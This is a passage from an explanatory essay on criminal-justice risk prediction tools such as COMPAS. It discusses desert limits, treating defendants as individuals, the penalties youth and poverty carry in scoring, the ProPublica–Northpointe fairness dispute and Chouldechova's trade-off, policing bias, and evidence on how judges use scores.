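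That answer works only if the legal limits reflect what people deserve. Bambauer and Roth (2021) used the same survey method to measure how much prison time people would accept to avoid being the victim of various crimes. They found that judges routinely impose sentences more than ten times as long as the time respondents thought equal to the harm. What someone deserves doesn't depend only on harm, since an attempted murder deserves punishment even if it injures nobody. But if the upper limits are far too high, a judge can add years to a sentence because of a forecast and still stay within them.

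Judges could instead use risk only to keep people out of prison, which was the aim of a tool Virginia introduced for nonviolent offenders. Suppose 100 people would each get a year in prison, and the court puts the 25 with the lowest scores under supervision in the community. A harmless person with a high score still serves a year, but would have served it without the tool. A wrong low score mainly harms the public, if the person commits a crime that prison would have prevented.

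This arrangement protects the other 75 people only as long as their sentences don't rise. But the tool could lead to longer sentences if lawmakers, expecting it to produce leniency, increase the usual sentence to 18 months, or if a judge treats a high score as a reason to add time.

### Using a forecast to offer help

If officials respond to a forecast by offering help, a mistake usually harms the person much less than a night in jail would. In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) argue that researchers should use crime data to find out what causes crime and how to reduce it, not to predict who will commit it. A prediction based on someone's past can give a court a reason not to release them, but it doesn't show what would make release safer.

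The usual statistical methods find factors that correlate with crime, whether or not they cause it. Suppose homeless people return to jail more often than others. Housing them will reduce crime if homelessness is part of the cause, but not if addiction causes both the homelessness and the crime. Barabas and colleagues propose using machine learning to find possible causes, then studying those with methods designed to test cause and effect.

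*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Johnson County, Kansas. The researchers used jail, police, ambulance and health records to predict which people would return to the county jail within a year, and tested whether help worked. At any one time, about 8,000 residents were eligible because they had left jail in the past three years and had some history of mental health or substance problems.

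The researchers randomly assigned these people to an outreach group or a control group. Each month, the county's mental health team got 100 names from the outreach group, with 40 from the top of the risk ranking, 40 from the middle and 20 from the lower part. The staff didn't know anyone's risk level. They phoned each person and then tried a home visit, which they replaced with a letter during the pandemic. People in the control group could still use the county's existing services. For the highest-risk people, the results after a year were:

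| Outcome | Control group | Estimated effect of outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used county mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Arrested in either of the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| Booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | 0.08 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the outreach did nothing. The outreach almost certainly led more people to use mental health services, but it may not have kept anyone out of jail. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on jail bookings runs from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 5. The results for arrests and days in jail are more encouraging, but are also not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

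The results are harder to interpret because the county jailed far fewer people once the pandemic began. Rodolfa and colleagues also give two different sample sizes for the highest-risk group, 1,009 people in the text and 508 in a table. Among people with lower scores, the effects on arrests and jail were small and went in different directions.

The model predicted who would return to jail, but it did not predict who would benefit from the outreach. The researchers had suspected that outreach would help people at moderate risk more than those at highest risk, who might need far more than a phone call. They could test this only because they included people with lower scores and had a control group at each risk level.

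About half of the highest-risk control group didn't return to jail, so many people in the outreach group probably wouldn't have either. For them, the mistaken prediction meant an unexpected call or visit. They also lost some privacy, because the county had combined their health and police records to produce the score. They could turn the mental health team away, but the families on Pasco County's list faced repeated visits from deputies, who sometimes arrested them.

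## Does a score deny a person treatment as an individual?

The Johnson County model ranked people by how often others with similar records had gone back to jail. Someone who got an unwanted phone call because of that ranking had little to complain about, but a defendant kept in jail for the same kind of reason can object more strongly that he is losing his freedom because of what other people did.

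Jorgensen (2021) points out in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* that a score rests on observations of other people. It may take into account the defendant's own acts, such as past crimes, but the tool needs data on how other people later behaved to turn those acts into a forecast. This would be true even if the tool had perfect records and no racial bias. Critics say that using such scores makes it a crime to belong to a reference class.

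American judges accepted a similar complaint about past crimes. Charles Shonubi had smuggled heroin into the country on eight trips, and the trial court estimated the total by multiplying the amount officials found on him by eight. He appealed, and the appeals court sent the case back. Prosecutors then based a new estimate on what other smugglers had carried through the same airport. The appeals court sent the case back again because these figures related "to drug trafficking generally and not to Shonubi specifically".

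### Generalisations that nobody minds

Generalising about people is sometimes acceptable, so the complaint can't be that courts should never do it. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, imagines a lost five-year-old in a grocery store who expects someone in a uniform to help. The child is judging a stranger by a group, and has done nothing wrong. Universities reject applicants who never finished high school, and a choir can turn away tone-deaf people, as Shin (2016) points out in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons Over Groups*. Even trusting a witness means relying on how accurate witnesses generally are, as Schauer argued.

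COMPAS can use up to 137 facts about a person, which makes it far more personal than a law that gives every burglar the same sentence. Wanting more personal treatment is therefore not a reason to object to such a score.

American discrimination law has a narrower rule. The Los Angeles water department made female employees pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the department, even though the generalisation was true. But Shin notes that this protection covers only certain groups, such as those defined by race, sex or religion. An employer who dislikes people from St. Louis can probably refuse to hire them. The rule helps explain why risk tools leave out race, but not what might be wrong with considering someone's neighbourhood.

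### Three accounts of the right

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that treating people as individuals means using all reasonably available "relevant information, statistical or non-statistical". On this view, a judge who uses a score wrongs the defendant only if the judge ignores the rest of the file.

One problem is that this seems to be a general duty to be careful with evidence. Taken literally, it would also require a court to use any fact that improves the forecast, including race. Beeghly also describes a man raised in a closed sect who sees gay protesters from a bus and silently thinks of them as degenerates. He may have used all the information he could reasonably get, yet still seems to have wronged them.

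In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) also accepts generalisations but requires respect for a person's autonomy. According to Beeghly, this account has two conditions. A judge must give reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of how the defendant has shaped his own life. And when predicting what the defendant will choose, the judge must not belittle his capacity to make that choice.

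Jorgensen sees the right as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. One person's crimes don't weaken another person's claim to be left alone, even if the two have a lot in common. A court could use a fact to predict crime only under these conditions:

- People can control whether the fact is true of them.
- They can find out that it counts, so that they can avoid it or campaign against its use.
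- Any burden they can't avoid brings a larger benefit to the same people who bear it.

Publishing the list might help criminals avoid detection. Jorgensen replies that this matters only if they can easily change a listed fact about themselves and still commit the crime. If the police announce that buying a large amount of ammonium nitrate fertiliser will attract attention, innocent people can avoid buying that much unless they have a good reason to, and a bomb-maker who does the same loses an easy source of explosives.

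Applied to four facts that risk tools use, the accounts give roughly these results:

| Fact | Lippert-Rasmussen | Eidelson | Jorgensen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | Use them | Use them as evidence of past choices | Probably allowed |
| Age | Use it | Allowed, but not in place of evidence about choices | Not allowed |
| Neighbourhood | Use it if it improves the forecast | Same as age | Not allowed |
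| A relative's record | Use it if it improves the forecast | Shows someone else's choices, so it deserves little weight | Not allowed |

Prior convictions are the easiest factor to defend because a person can usually avoid them by obeying the law. But they also depend on where the police patrol, which is the kind of reason Jorgensen gives for not counting earlier contact with the police. Someone convicted at 19, before the local court adopted a tool, also had no warning that the conviction would later count toward a score.

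The three accounts differ most clearly over the use of a relative's record. Suppose two burglars have identical histories, except that one has a father who went to prison. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's account, the court should use that fact if sons of prisoners reoffend more often. Eidelson's account doesn't clearly forbid this, as long as the court gives proper weight to the son's own choices. Only Jorgensen's account clearly explains why the son can object, since it makes it relevant that he couldn't have done anything about his father's crime.

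Jorgensen would remove age, which leaves only earlier convictions from the simple formula that matched COMPAS. She admits that the remaining facts may not predict well enough to be worth using. She thinks white-collar crime is a more promising use of prediction, because it has more victims per offence and the people under suspicion can usually bear some extra scrutiny.

### How youth counts twice

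Two of the seven points in the 21-year-old defendant's new-arrest score came from his age. If the police had arrested him after his 23rd birthday, he would have had five points. Mapping Pretrial Injustice, a website about these tools, points out that three earlier violent convictions would also have added two points.

Before trial, the judge is supposed to consider risk and not blame, so youth can only count against a defendant. At sentencing it should also count in the defendant's favour, because courts generally regard young people as less to blame for what they do. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) examines this conflict. Mapping Pretrial Injustice quotes the paper's finding that age alone explains almost 60% of the variation in COMPAS scores. San Quentin News' *Risk assessment tools designed against youth offenders* quotes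 its finding that 18-year-old defendants score, on average, twice as high as 40-year-olds.

Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, gives the points from a Missouri scale that ran from −8 (worst) to 7 (best):

| Difference between two defendants | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Under 22 instead of over 45 | 3 |
| Unemployed without a high school diploma, instead of employed with one | 3 |
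| Has been in prison | 1 |
| Has escaped from prison | 1 |
| Committed a more serious crime this time | 0 |

Suppose a 19-year-old and a 40-year-old commit the same robbery. The judge thinks the older man deserves four years and the younger man three, because he is less mature. The younger man's risk score is high, mostly because of his age, so the judge adds a year for risk and both men get four. That may be a reasonable balance. But if the report gives only the label "high risk", the judge may take it as a sign of bad character and withdraw the discount for youth as well. The 19-year-old then gets five years, one more than the older man, because of his age, even though his age made him less to blame.

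Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) notes that a judge can consider youth as a reason for less blame as well as a sign of higher risk, whereas youth only raises a risk score. The same can be true of mental illness, addiction and poverty, which may also make someone both less blameworthy and more likely to reoffend. Showing the judge how many points came from age would help, but the judge would still have to decide how to weigh the reduced blame against the added risk.

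Only people who are back in court in middle age benefit from getting fewer points for their age. This weakens the defense that the burden evens out over a lifetime because everyone is young once.

### Sex and poverty at sentencing

When Starr wrote in 2014, courts in at least 20 American states were using risk tools in some or all sentencing decisions. Many of the tools added points for being male, unemployed or poorly educated. Starr argues that this is unconstitutional discrimination and bad policy, relying mainly on two Supreme Court cases.

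In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women for some kinds of alcohol, even though the state showed that police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of young women. In *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), a court had revoked a man's probation because he couldn't pay his fine. Georgia argued that poor people were more likely to commit crimes. The Court replied that the state couldn't treat him as dangerous "solely by lumping him together with other poor persons".

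Starr also worries about the message this sends to poor people. If a judge adds months to someone's sentence because they have no job, poor people have good reason to think the system is rigged against them. Imprisonment already affects poor neighbourhoods most, and scoring people on such factors would send still more of their residents to prison.

Defenders of the tools have several replies, one of which is that ignoring sex is unfair to women. Suppose 40% of 800 men and 20% of 200 women with the same record will reoffend. A tool that leaves out sex gives everyone a 36% risk, so the men's crimes raise the women's scores well above their actual risk. Starr answers that the drinking law could have been defended the same way, since a single higher age would have punished young women for young men's drunk driving. This answers the legal point, but not the complaint that ignoring sex is unfair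 to women. How much women would lose is uncertain. The LSI-R, a widely used tool, doesn't count sex, and some criminologists think it misjudges women, but a review covering 14,737 women found it as accurate for them as for men.

Another reply is that judges already guess at risk, probably using the same facts, and a tool only makes the guess more accurate. Starr tested part of this claim with a small experiment in which people sentenced two fictional defendants for similar crimes. People who saw only the facts gave the longer sentence to the more blameworthy man, while those who also saw risk scores gave it to the other man, whom the scores rated riskier. The scores seem to have made people care more about risk, though Starr cautions that real judges might behave differently.

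The drafters of a revised model penal code argued that a court that refused to use reasonably accurate predictions would knowingly allow crimes it could have prevented. Starr's best answer is that the disputed facts add little accuracy once a tool includes criminal history. If so, courts can drop them with little loss of safety. If a particular tool does depend on them for its accuracy, the conflict between safety and equal treatment is harder to avoid.

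Courts could also use scores only to shorten sentences, but less disadvantaged people would get most of the leniency. Virginia diverts nonviolent offenders with low scores from prison, but young men find it very hard to qualify, according to a report on its tool. Jorgensen fears that once only poor and powerless people face the harshest treatment, the majority will lose interest in reforming it.

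### Penalties for bad luck

The legal scholar Tatiana Dancy makes a broader case against this in the book *Artificial Justice* (2023). Dancy's summary of the book, *Algorithms that predict crime are watching*, lists misfortunes that raise the scores of the people who suffered them. The British tool OASys records whether someone has suffered domestic violence, and COMPAS covers childhood abuse and parents' divorce. Dancy argues that the state should punish people for what they did wrong and not for "the cards we have been dealt".

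Dancy also says that penalising people for facts they can't easily change treats them as if they can't help making bad choices, but this doesn't follow. Beeghly gives the example of someone who expects a woman at a party to pick up a baby because most women like babies. That would disparage her autonomy if the person thought biology forced her to pick it up, but a statistical expectation leaves her free to ignore the baby. A 30% risk of reoffending leaves a defendant at least as free. Dancy's point about luck doesn't need the claim about choices, because a man who suffered abuse as a child can reasonably object to spending longer in prison for it even if everyone agrees that he makes his own choices.

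Sabera, who argues in a 2025 paper for banning predictions from sentencing and policing, thinks Jorgensen's conditions are too weak to prevent such penalties. The COMPAS questionnaire includes questions about how often people feel discouraged and whether their friends have been arrested. Someone who grew up in a poor, heavily policed area is likely to give worse answers, even though people may seem to have some control over both. Sabera also objects that Jorgensen's approach would be harsher on fraud than on murder, since it allows predictions for fraud but not for murder. This is a good objection to longer sentences for fraudsters, but not to using a forecast to choose which companies to audit, because an audit punishes nobody.

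Sabera bases the ban on Eidelson's two conditions, but they don't clearly support it. Eidelson allows statistics that reflect a person's own choices and leave open that he may choose differently in future, and a score based on convictions could meet both conditions. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, add that locking someone up can violate his autonomy without ignoring his individuality. Sabera's argument from desert, that a court shouldn't punish anyone for a crime he hasn't committed, is therefore stronger.

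### Whether an estimate can wrong someone

These objections are mostly about what courts do with scores, but some philosophers think a belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. Jorgensen cites Rima Basu as one of those who think this about diminishing conclusions drawn from statistics. Suppose a shop assistant concludes from a teenager's age and address that he is a thief, but serves him politely. If the teenager found out, he might reasonably want an apology for the belief itself, not only for the risk of being treated badly.

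One objection is that an accurate estimate wrongs no one. Richard Arneson, whom Beeghly quotes, sees "nothing morally untoward" in responding to people on the basis of statistical indicators. If 12% of people with a certain score commit violence, a judge who puts the risk for someone with that score at 12% has made no mistake, and it would be odd for the judge to apologise.

Both sides can be right, because the assistant and the judge believe different things. The assistant believes that the teenager is a thief. That may well be false, and his age and address can't show that it's true. The judge believes only that a fairly small share of similar people will be violent. A judge who concludes from a 12% risk that a man is violent makes the assistant's mistake. The judge may also act wrongly by considering certain facts, such as a father's conviction, even if the resulting number is accurate.

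Jorgensen suggests that the wrong often begins when someone uses the estimate to justify harm. The more serious the harm, the harder it should be for new information to overturn the judgement behind it. If a judge knows only a defendant's score, an hour talking to his employer or former partner might change the estimate from 35% to 10% or 60%. Jailing him without speaking to them would be reckless. But this is mainly an argument for finding out more, and it applies equally to a judge who relies on a single witness.

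### Predicting a person and addressing one

A court also orders defendants to return on a set date and to stay away from the victim, which makes sense only if they can decide whether to obey. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) argues that the law has traditionally treated people as having an open future, whereas an algorithm infers their future from their "statistical peers". A defendant's own reasons for staying out of trouble then matter less than what he has in common with past offenders.

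The two attitudes are different. If the judge asks the 21-year-old whether he will leave the victim alone, "there's a 70% chance" would be an alarming reply, even if it matched his score. The judge wants him to decide, and he can't do that by looking up what other people did. But the judge can't decide for him, and has to form some expectation of what he will do.

A calibrated estimate is compatible with addressing a person as someone who can decide otherwise. An estimate of 30% means that about 30% of people with the same score will be arrested again, and the other 70% may include many who were tempted to commit a crime and decided against it. People often combine the two attitudes in ordinary life. You can doubt that a friend will stop drinking and still ask him to, listen to his plan and hope he proves you wrong.

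A score conflicts with treating a defendant as an individual when the judge relies on it instead of listening to him. Suppose he says that he has moved away from the victim and started a job. The Public Safety Assessment doesn't include either fact, so his score stays the same. The judge can still consider what he says and release him on the condition that he stays away from the victim, which leaves him to decide whether to comply. If the judge jails him instead, he can't show that he would have stayed away.

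## Can a tool's errors be shared equally between groups?

American risk tools leave out race, but they can still wrongly label Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. If two groups have different rearrest rates, a tool whose high-risk label is equally reliable for both will usually mislabel a larger share of the people who are not rearrested in the group with the higher rate. A 2016 dispute about COMPAS, one of these tools, made the problem widely known.

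### ProPublica's study of COMPAS

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, compared two people arrested for petty theft in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 when she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 together, and dropped both when a woman ran after them. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 when police arrested him for shoplifting tools worth $86.35. Borden had four juvenile misdemeanours, while Prater had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 out of 10 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

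Two cases can't establish a pattern, and Borden's youth would have raised her score whatever her race. The journalists therefore obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They used names and birth dates to find these people in court records, and a check of 400 cases found that about 4% of the matches were wrong. They counted any score of 5 or more as a high-risk label, although COMPAS calls 5 to 7 "medium". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind these figures:

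| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of people with a new arrest whom the tool missed | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. When only scores of 8 or more counted as higher risk, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, which was a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger ratio.

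Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied in its *Response to ProPublica* that it "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It based its argument on the last row of the table. Black and white defendants with the label were arrested again at about the same rate, so the label meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Other researchers who checked the scores one by one also found them well calibrated for both.

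Matias Barenstein's *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes a flaw in ProPublica's data. The journalists left out people with less than two years of records unless they had a new arrest, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36% to 45%. The mistake hardly affected the false positive rates, so the racial gap remains. But it made the labels appear to be right about 61% of the time overall, when at the corrected rearrest rate they would be right about 52% of the time.

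### How both sides could be right

ProPublica measured what share of people with no new arrest had the label, while Northpointe measured what share of people with the label had a new arrest. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed how the two measures are connected.

Let b be a group's base rate, v the positive predictive value, and m the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses. In a group of N people:

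1. The tool correctly labels (1 − m) × b × N people.
2. For each correct label, there are (1 − v) ÷ v wrong ones.
3. The number of wrong labels is therefore (1 − m) × b × N × (1 − v) ÷ v.

Dividing this by the (1 − b) × N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same for two groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, 60% of labels are right (v = 0.6), and the tool misses 40% of the people with a new arrest (m = 0.4):

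| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correct labels | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong labels | 200 | 120 |
| People without a new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| **False positive rate** | **40%** | **17%** |

A developer could produce this gap without intending to, and even without knowing anyone's race. The gap would disappear if the groups had the same base rate or if the tool made no mistakes. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. Outside special cases like these, a tool that is calibrated for both groups can't also give them the same average score among people who reoffend and the same average score among people who don't.

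A court could equalise the false positive rates, but it would have to give up something else. Chouldechova calculates that if the label had to be right 59% of the time for both groups, lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to that of white defendants would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, compared with the 28% COMPAS misses now. Alternatively, the court could set a higher cut-off for Black defendants, which would make their labels right more often. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the better choice, but a Black and a white defendant with the same score and estimated risk could then get different labels.

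### Which measure matters to the person judged

Defendants who will not be arrested again have good reason to care about the false positive rate, because they may get the label anyway. Suppose a court gives two years to everyone with the label and one year to everyone else. With ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would not be arrested again would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not be arrested again.

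Differences in criminal records explain only part of this gap. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Chouldechova found that the odds of having the label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. COMPAS uses many other facts, which may account for the rest.

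In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended a measure based on errors. She argued that a label's being equally reliable for each group bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, but fairness is usually about what the judge does. She would compare the number of people wrongly labelled high-risk with the number of reoffenders the tool missed, because a court sets its cut-off according to how bad it thinks each mistake is. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly labelled about 1.5 Black defendants high-risk for every one it missed, compared with 0.8 among white defendants. A court might choose those ratios if it cared less about wrongly jailing Black people. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof of it.

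Hellman's ratio is easier to equalize between groups than the false positive rate. In the example with 1,000 people in each group, the tool makes one false positive for every false negative in both groups, even though the false positive rates are 40% and 17%. A tool can therefore have equally reliable labels and the same ratio in both groups when base rates differ.

A group's false positive rate can also fall without making anyone better off. Suppose the police arrest another 500 harmless people from the first group, all of whom get low scores and are not arrested again. The group's false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%, because the tool has still wrongly labelled 200 people, but the number with no new arrest has risen from 500 to 1,000. The groups now look almost equal, but only because the police needlessly arrested 500 people.

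The philosopher Brian Hedden went further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), arguing that fairness doesn't require most of the proposed group measures. He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. Forecasting each toss from the mark alone seems perfectly fair. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in room A have coins with a 75% chance of heads, and the other 40 have coins with a 25% chance. In room B, only 20 of the 100 people have 75% coins, and the rest have 25% coins. Predicting heads for every 75% coin would be right 75% of the time in both rooms, but the false positive rate would be 33% in room A and 8% in room B.

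Hedden thinks only one of the measures he considers, calibration within each group, might be necessary for fairness. It isn't sufficient, because a tool that gave every Black defendant a 51% risk and every white defendant 39% would be calibrated for both groups in ProPublica's data, yet it would ignore everything about the defendants except their race.

One could object that people get their coins by chance, whereas a defendant's risk may partly result from discrimination. Hedden can answer that the injustice then lies in society, or in how a court uses the forecast, and not in the forecast itself. That distinction is useful to anyone trying to fix the problem, but it doesn't make it fair to jail the defendant.

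### Forecasts from an unequal past

Sandra Mayson, who also proposed the parity principle, argued in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that any forecast based on an unequal past will repeat the inequality. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, a tool trained on those arrests will predict more arrests of Black people in future. Removing race from the data doesn't solve this, because much of the same information can be inferred from other facts about people. Going back to human judgement doesn't solve it either, since judges also learn from the past. Mayson suggests that courts avoid predicting outcomes such as minor arrests, which may reflect policing more than crime, and respond to risk with support where they can.

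Even the finding that COMPAS labels were about equally reliable depends on using arrests as the outcome. Suppose 40% of labelled people in each of two groups have a new arrest, but police catch 80% of offenders in the first group and 50% in the second. If every arrest is correct, half of the labelled people in the first group committed a crime, compared with 80% in the second. A court that treated labelled people in both groups alike would be too harsh on the first group.

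Heavy policing can also make a tool worse at distinguishing people who will be violent from people who won't. Pollanen models a tool that counts recorded risk factors, such as earlier arrests and pending charges, and flags anyone with enough of them. In the model, two groups have the same rate of violence, and people who will be violent have the same records in both. But in the heavily policed group, people who won't be violent have more recorded risk factors because the police stop and arrest them more, so the tool flags more of them.

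In Pollanen's illustration, there are ten risk factors, and 3% of each group will be violent. Someone who won't be violent has a 15% chance of having each factor in the lightly policed group and a 35% chance in the heavily policed one. Out of 10,000 people in each group, the results would be roughly:

| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| People who will be violent | 300 | 300 |
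| Correct labels | 187 | 187 |
| Wrong labels | 107 | 1,436 |
| **Positive predictive value** | **64%** | **11%** |

A different cut-off for the heavily policed group might help, but Pollanen proves that the best label this kind of tool could give that group would still be no more reliable than the best label for the other group. To do better, the tool would need information that the extra policing hadn't distorted.

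The size of the gap in reliability depends on invented numbers. The label for the lightly policed group has a likelihood ratio of about 57, roughly ten times the top of the range for published tools, so a real tool is unlikely to be right 64% of the time. The example also assumes, unrealistically, that policing leaves the records of violent people unchanged. If they too had more recorded risk factors in the heavily policed group, the gap would shrink from about sixfold to fivefold in one version of the example.

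Pollanen finds a similar pattern in the COMPAS data. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants on average, but a false positive rate for violence 2.9 times as high. This fits the model, but we can't tell from the data how many of the extra risk factors came from policing and how many from differences in behaviour.

### Does fairness reduce safety?

If a court adjusts a tool to treat groups more equally, it may release more people who go on to commit crimes. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) used the Broward data to argue that this trade-off "can be large in practice". *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) disputes this because the usual way of measuring the trade-off counts arrests as crimes.

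They first estimate how race affects COMPAS scores and find that Black people score 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. They say this comparison controls for criminal history, but their list of variables has no count of earlier arrests or convictions. If the comparison left those out, differences in criminal records may explain some of the gap.

They then trained ordinary statistical models on the data and adjusted them in two ways. One adjustment aimed to label the same share of each group high-risk, and the other aimed to give both groups the same error rates. They tested the models on 1,244 people with known arrest records. Their counts add up to these totals:

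| Model | Black people labelled high-risk | Others labelled high-risk | Wrong labels | Missed new arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before equalising shares | 218 of 621 | 82 of 623 | 90 | 231 |
| After equalising shares | 14 of 621 | 9 of 623 | 3 | 421 |
| Before equalising errors | 296 of 621 | 135 of 623 | 141 | 151 |
| After equalising errors | 156 of 621 | 63 of 623 | 39 | 261 |

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the additional misses needn't lead to more crime. They cite evidence that Black people make up about 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. If a tool overestimates Black defendants' risk because of such arrests, lowering their scores could make it better at predicting crime even as it gets worse at predicting arrests. They say the adjustment doesn't reduce safety as long as it is no larger than the bias in the arrest data.

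That is a good objection to counting every missed arrest as a missed crime, but it doesn't justify the first adjustment. The adjusted model treats the groups almost equally because it labels only 23 of the 1,244 people high-risk. A court could also treat the groups equally by not using the tool. The adjusted model also misses 47 more new arrests among people who aren't Black, which bias against Black people can't explain.

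The second adjustment is more promising. Overall accuracy falls only from 76.5% to 75.9%, and there are 102 fewer wrong labels. But the model misses 110 more new arrests, and it still wrongly labels 7.5% of Black people who have no new arrest, compared with 2.7% of others. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai can't say how many of the missed arrests reflect real crimes, because nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes. They also admit that an adjustment could correct too much or too little.

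There are usually several equally accurate models for the same task, as Singh and Castillo found in Catalonia. A court could choose the one with the smallest racial gap without losing accuracy. But if the groups had different rearrest rates and the label had to be equally reliable for both, even that model couldn't have the same rates of both kinds of error for each group unless its predictions were perfect.

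## What do judges do with the scores, and do outcomes improve?

Even if a court used the fairest available model, a judge would still make the decision and could follow, adjust or ignore the score. The VRAG's developers argued that clinicians have to forecast anyway and should use the best evidence available. The same reasoning is the best argument for giving judges a score.

Formulas usually predict a little better than experts. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared formulas with expert judgement, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly beat the experts in a third to a half of the studies and clearly lost in 6% to 16%. Douglas and colleagues, who criticise the evidence behind most risk tools, agree that the unaided judgement of a judge or psychiatrist is typically more biased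 and less accurate than the tools.

This advantage is modest, and untrained people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023), from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, acknowledges that judges also often consider the facts these tools use. A tool mostly adds consistency, because it gives the same fact the same weight every time.

### The New York simulation

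A 2018 study of bail in New York City by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues gives the most optimistic estimate of what a formula could do. They trained a program on the records of released defendants and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to detain. The program could have reduced missed court dates by up to 25% while detaining as many people as the judges did, or detained up to 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. The study counted missed court dates as "crime" because New York law told judges to consider only the risk of flight.

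The judges seem to have made some large mistakes. They released about half of the defendants whom the program ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court. This finding doesn't depend on guessing whether jailed defendants would have missed court.

The larger gains depend on three assumptions. The first is that researchers can work out how detained defendants would have behaved, which Kleinberg and colleagues checked by comparing strict and lenient judges. The second is that judges were trying to prevent only the outcome the program predicted. A judge who released a young mother despite a high score may have been thinking of her children rather than misjudging her risk. The third is that the court would follow the program's recommendations. No American court works that way, so the simulation shows how much better the decisions could be, but not what happens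 when a judge gets a score.

### Kentucky and Virginia

A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider a risk prediction and recommended against money bail for low-risk or moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed how they set bail, but that the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Missed court dates and new arrests also rose a little. The change in bail-setting then faded as judges went back to their old habits.

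Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same law to study what influenced judges. Most judges could already see the predictions before 2011, and Albright estimates that they used them in about 80% of cases. The main change was the recommendation. Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. For defendants near the cut-off for high risk, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase in such decisions to the recommendation alone.

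The clearest evidence comes from people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the score added almost no information, yet decisions not to set money bail rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright suggests that judges who follow the official recommendation can share the blame with whoever wrote it if a released defendant commits a crime. Sharing the blame would help correct the imbalance between visible and invisible mistakes, but it doesn't improve the predictions. A recommendation to detain could protect judges from blame for jailing people in the same way.

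In 2002, Virginia began showing judges risk scores for some felony offenders, as part of its plan to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. The version published in 2024 reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

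Part of the reason is that the tool added points for youth, while judges systematically gave young defendants lenient sentences despite their high risk of reoffending. Judges still gave those points some weight. The Washington Informer reports from the study that the tool made defendants under 23 more likely to be locked up, by 4 percentage points, and lengthened their sentences by 12%, relative to older defendants.

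Some of this leniency may reflect the view that young people are less to blame. But if judges won't use age, one of the strongest predictors, a tool that depends on it will improve outcomes less than its accuracy suggests.

### Two randomised trials

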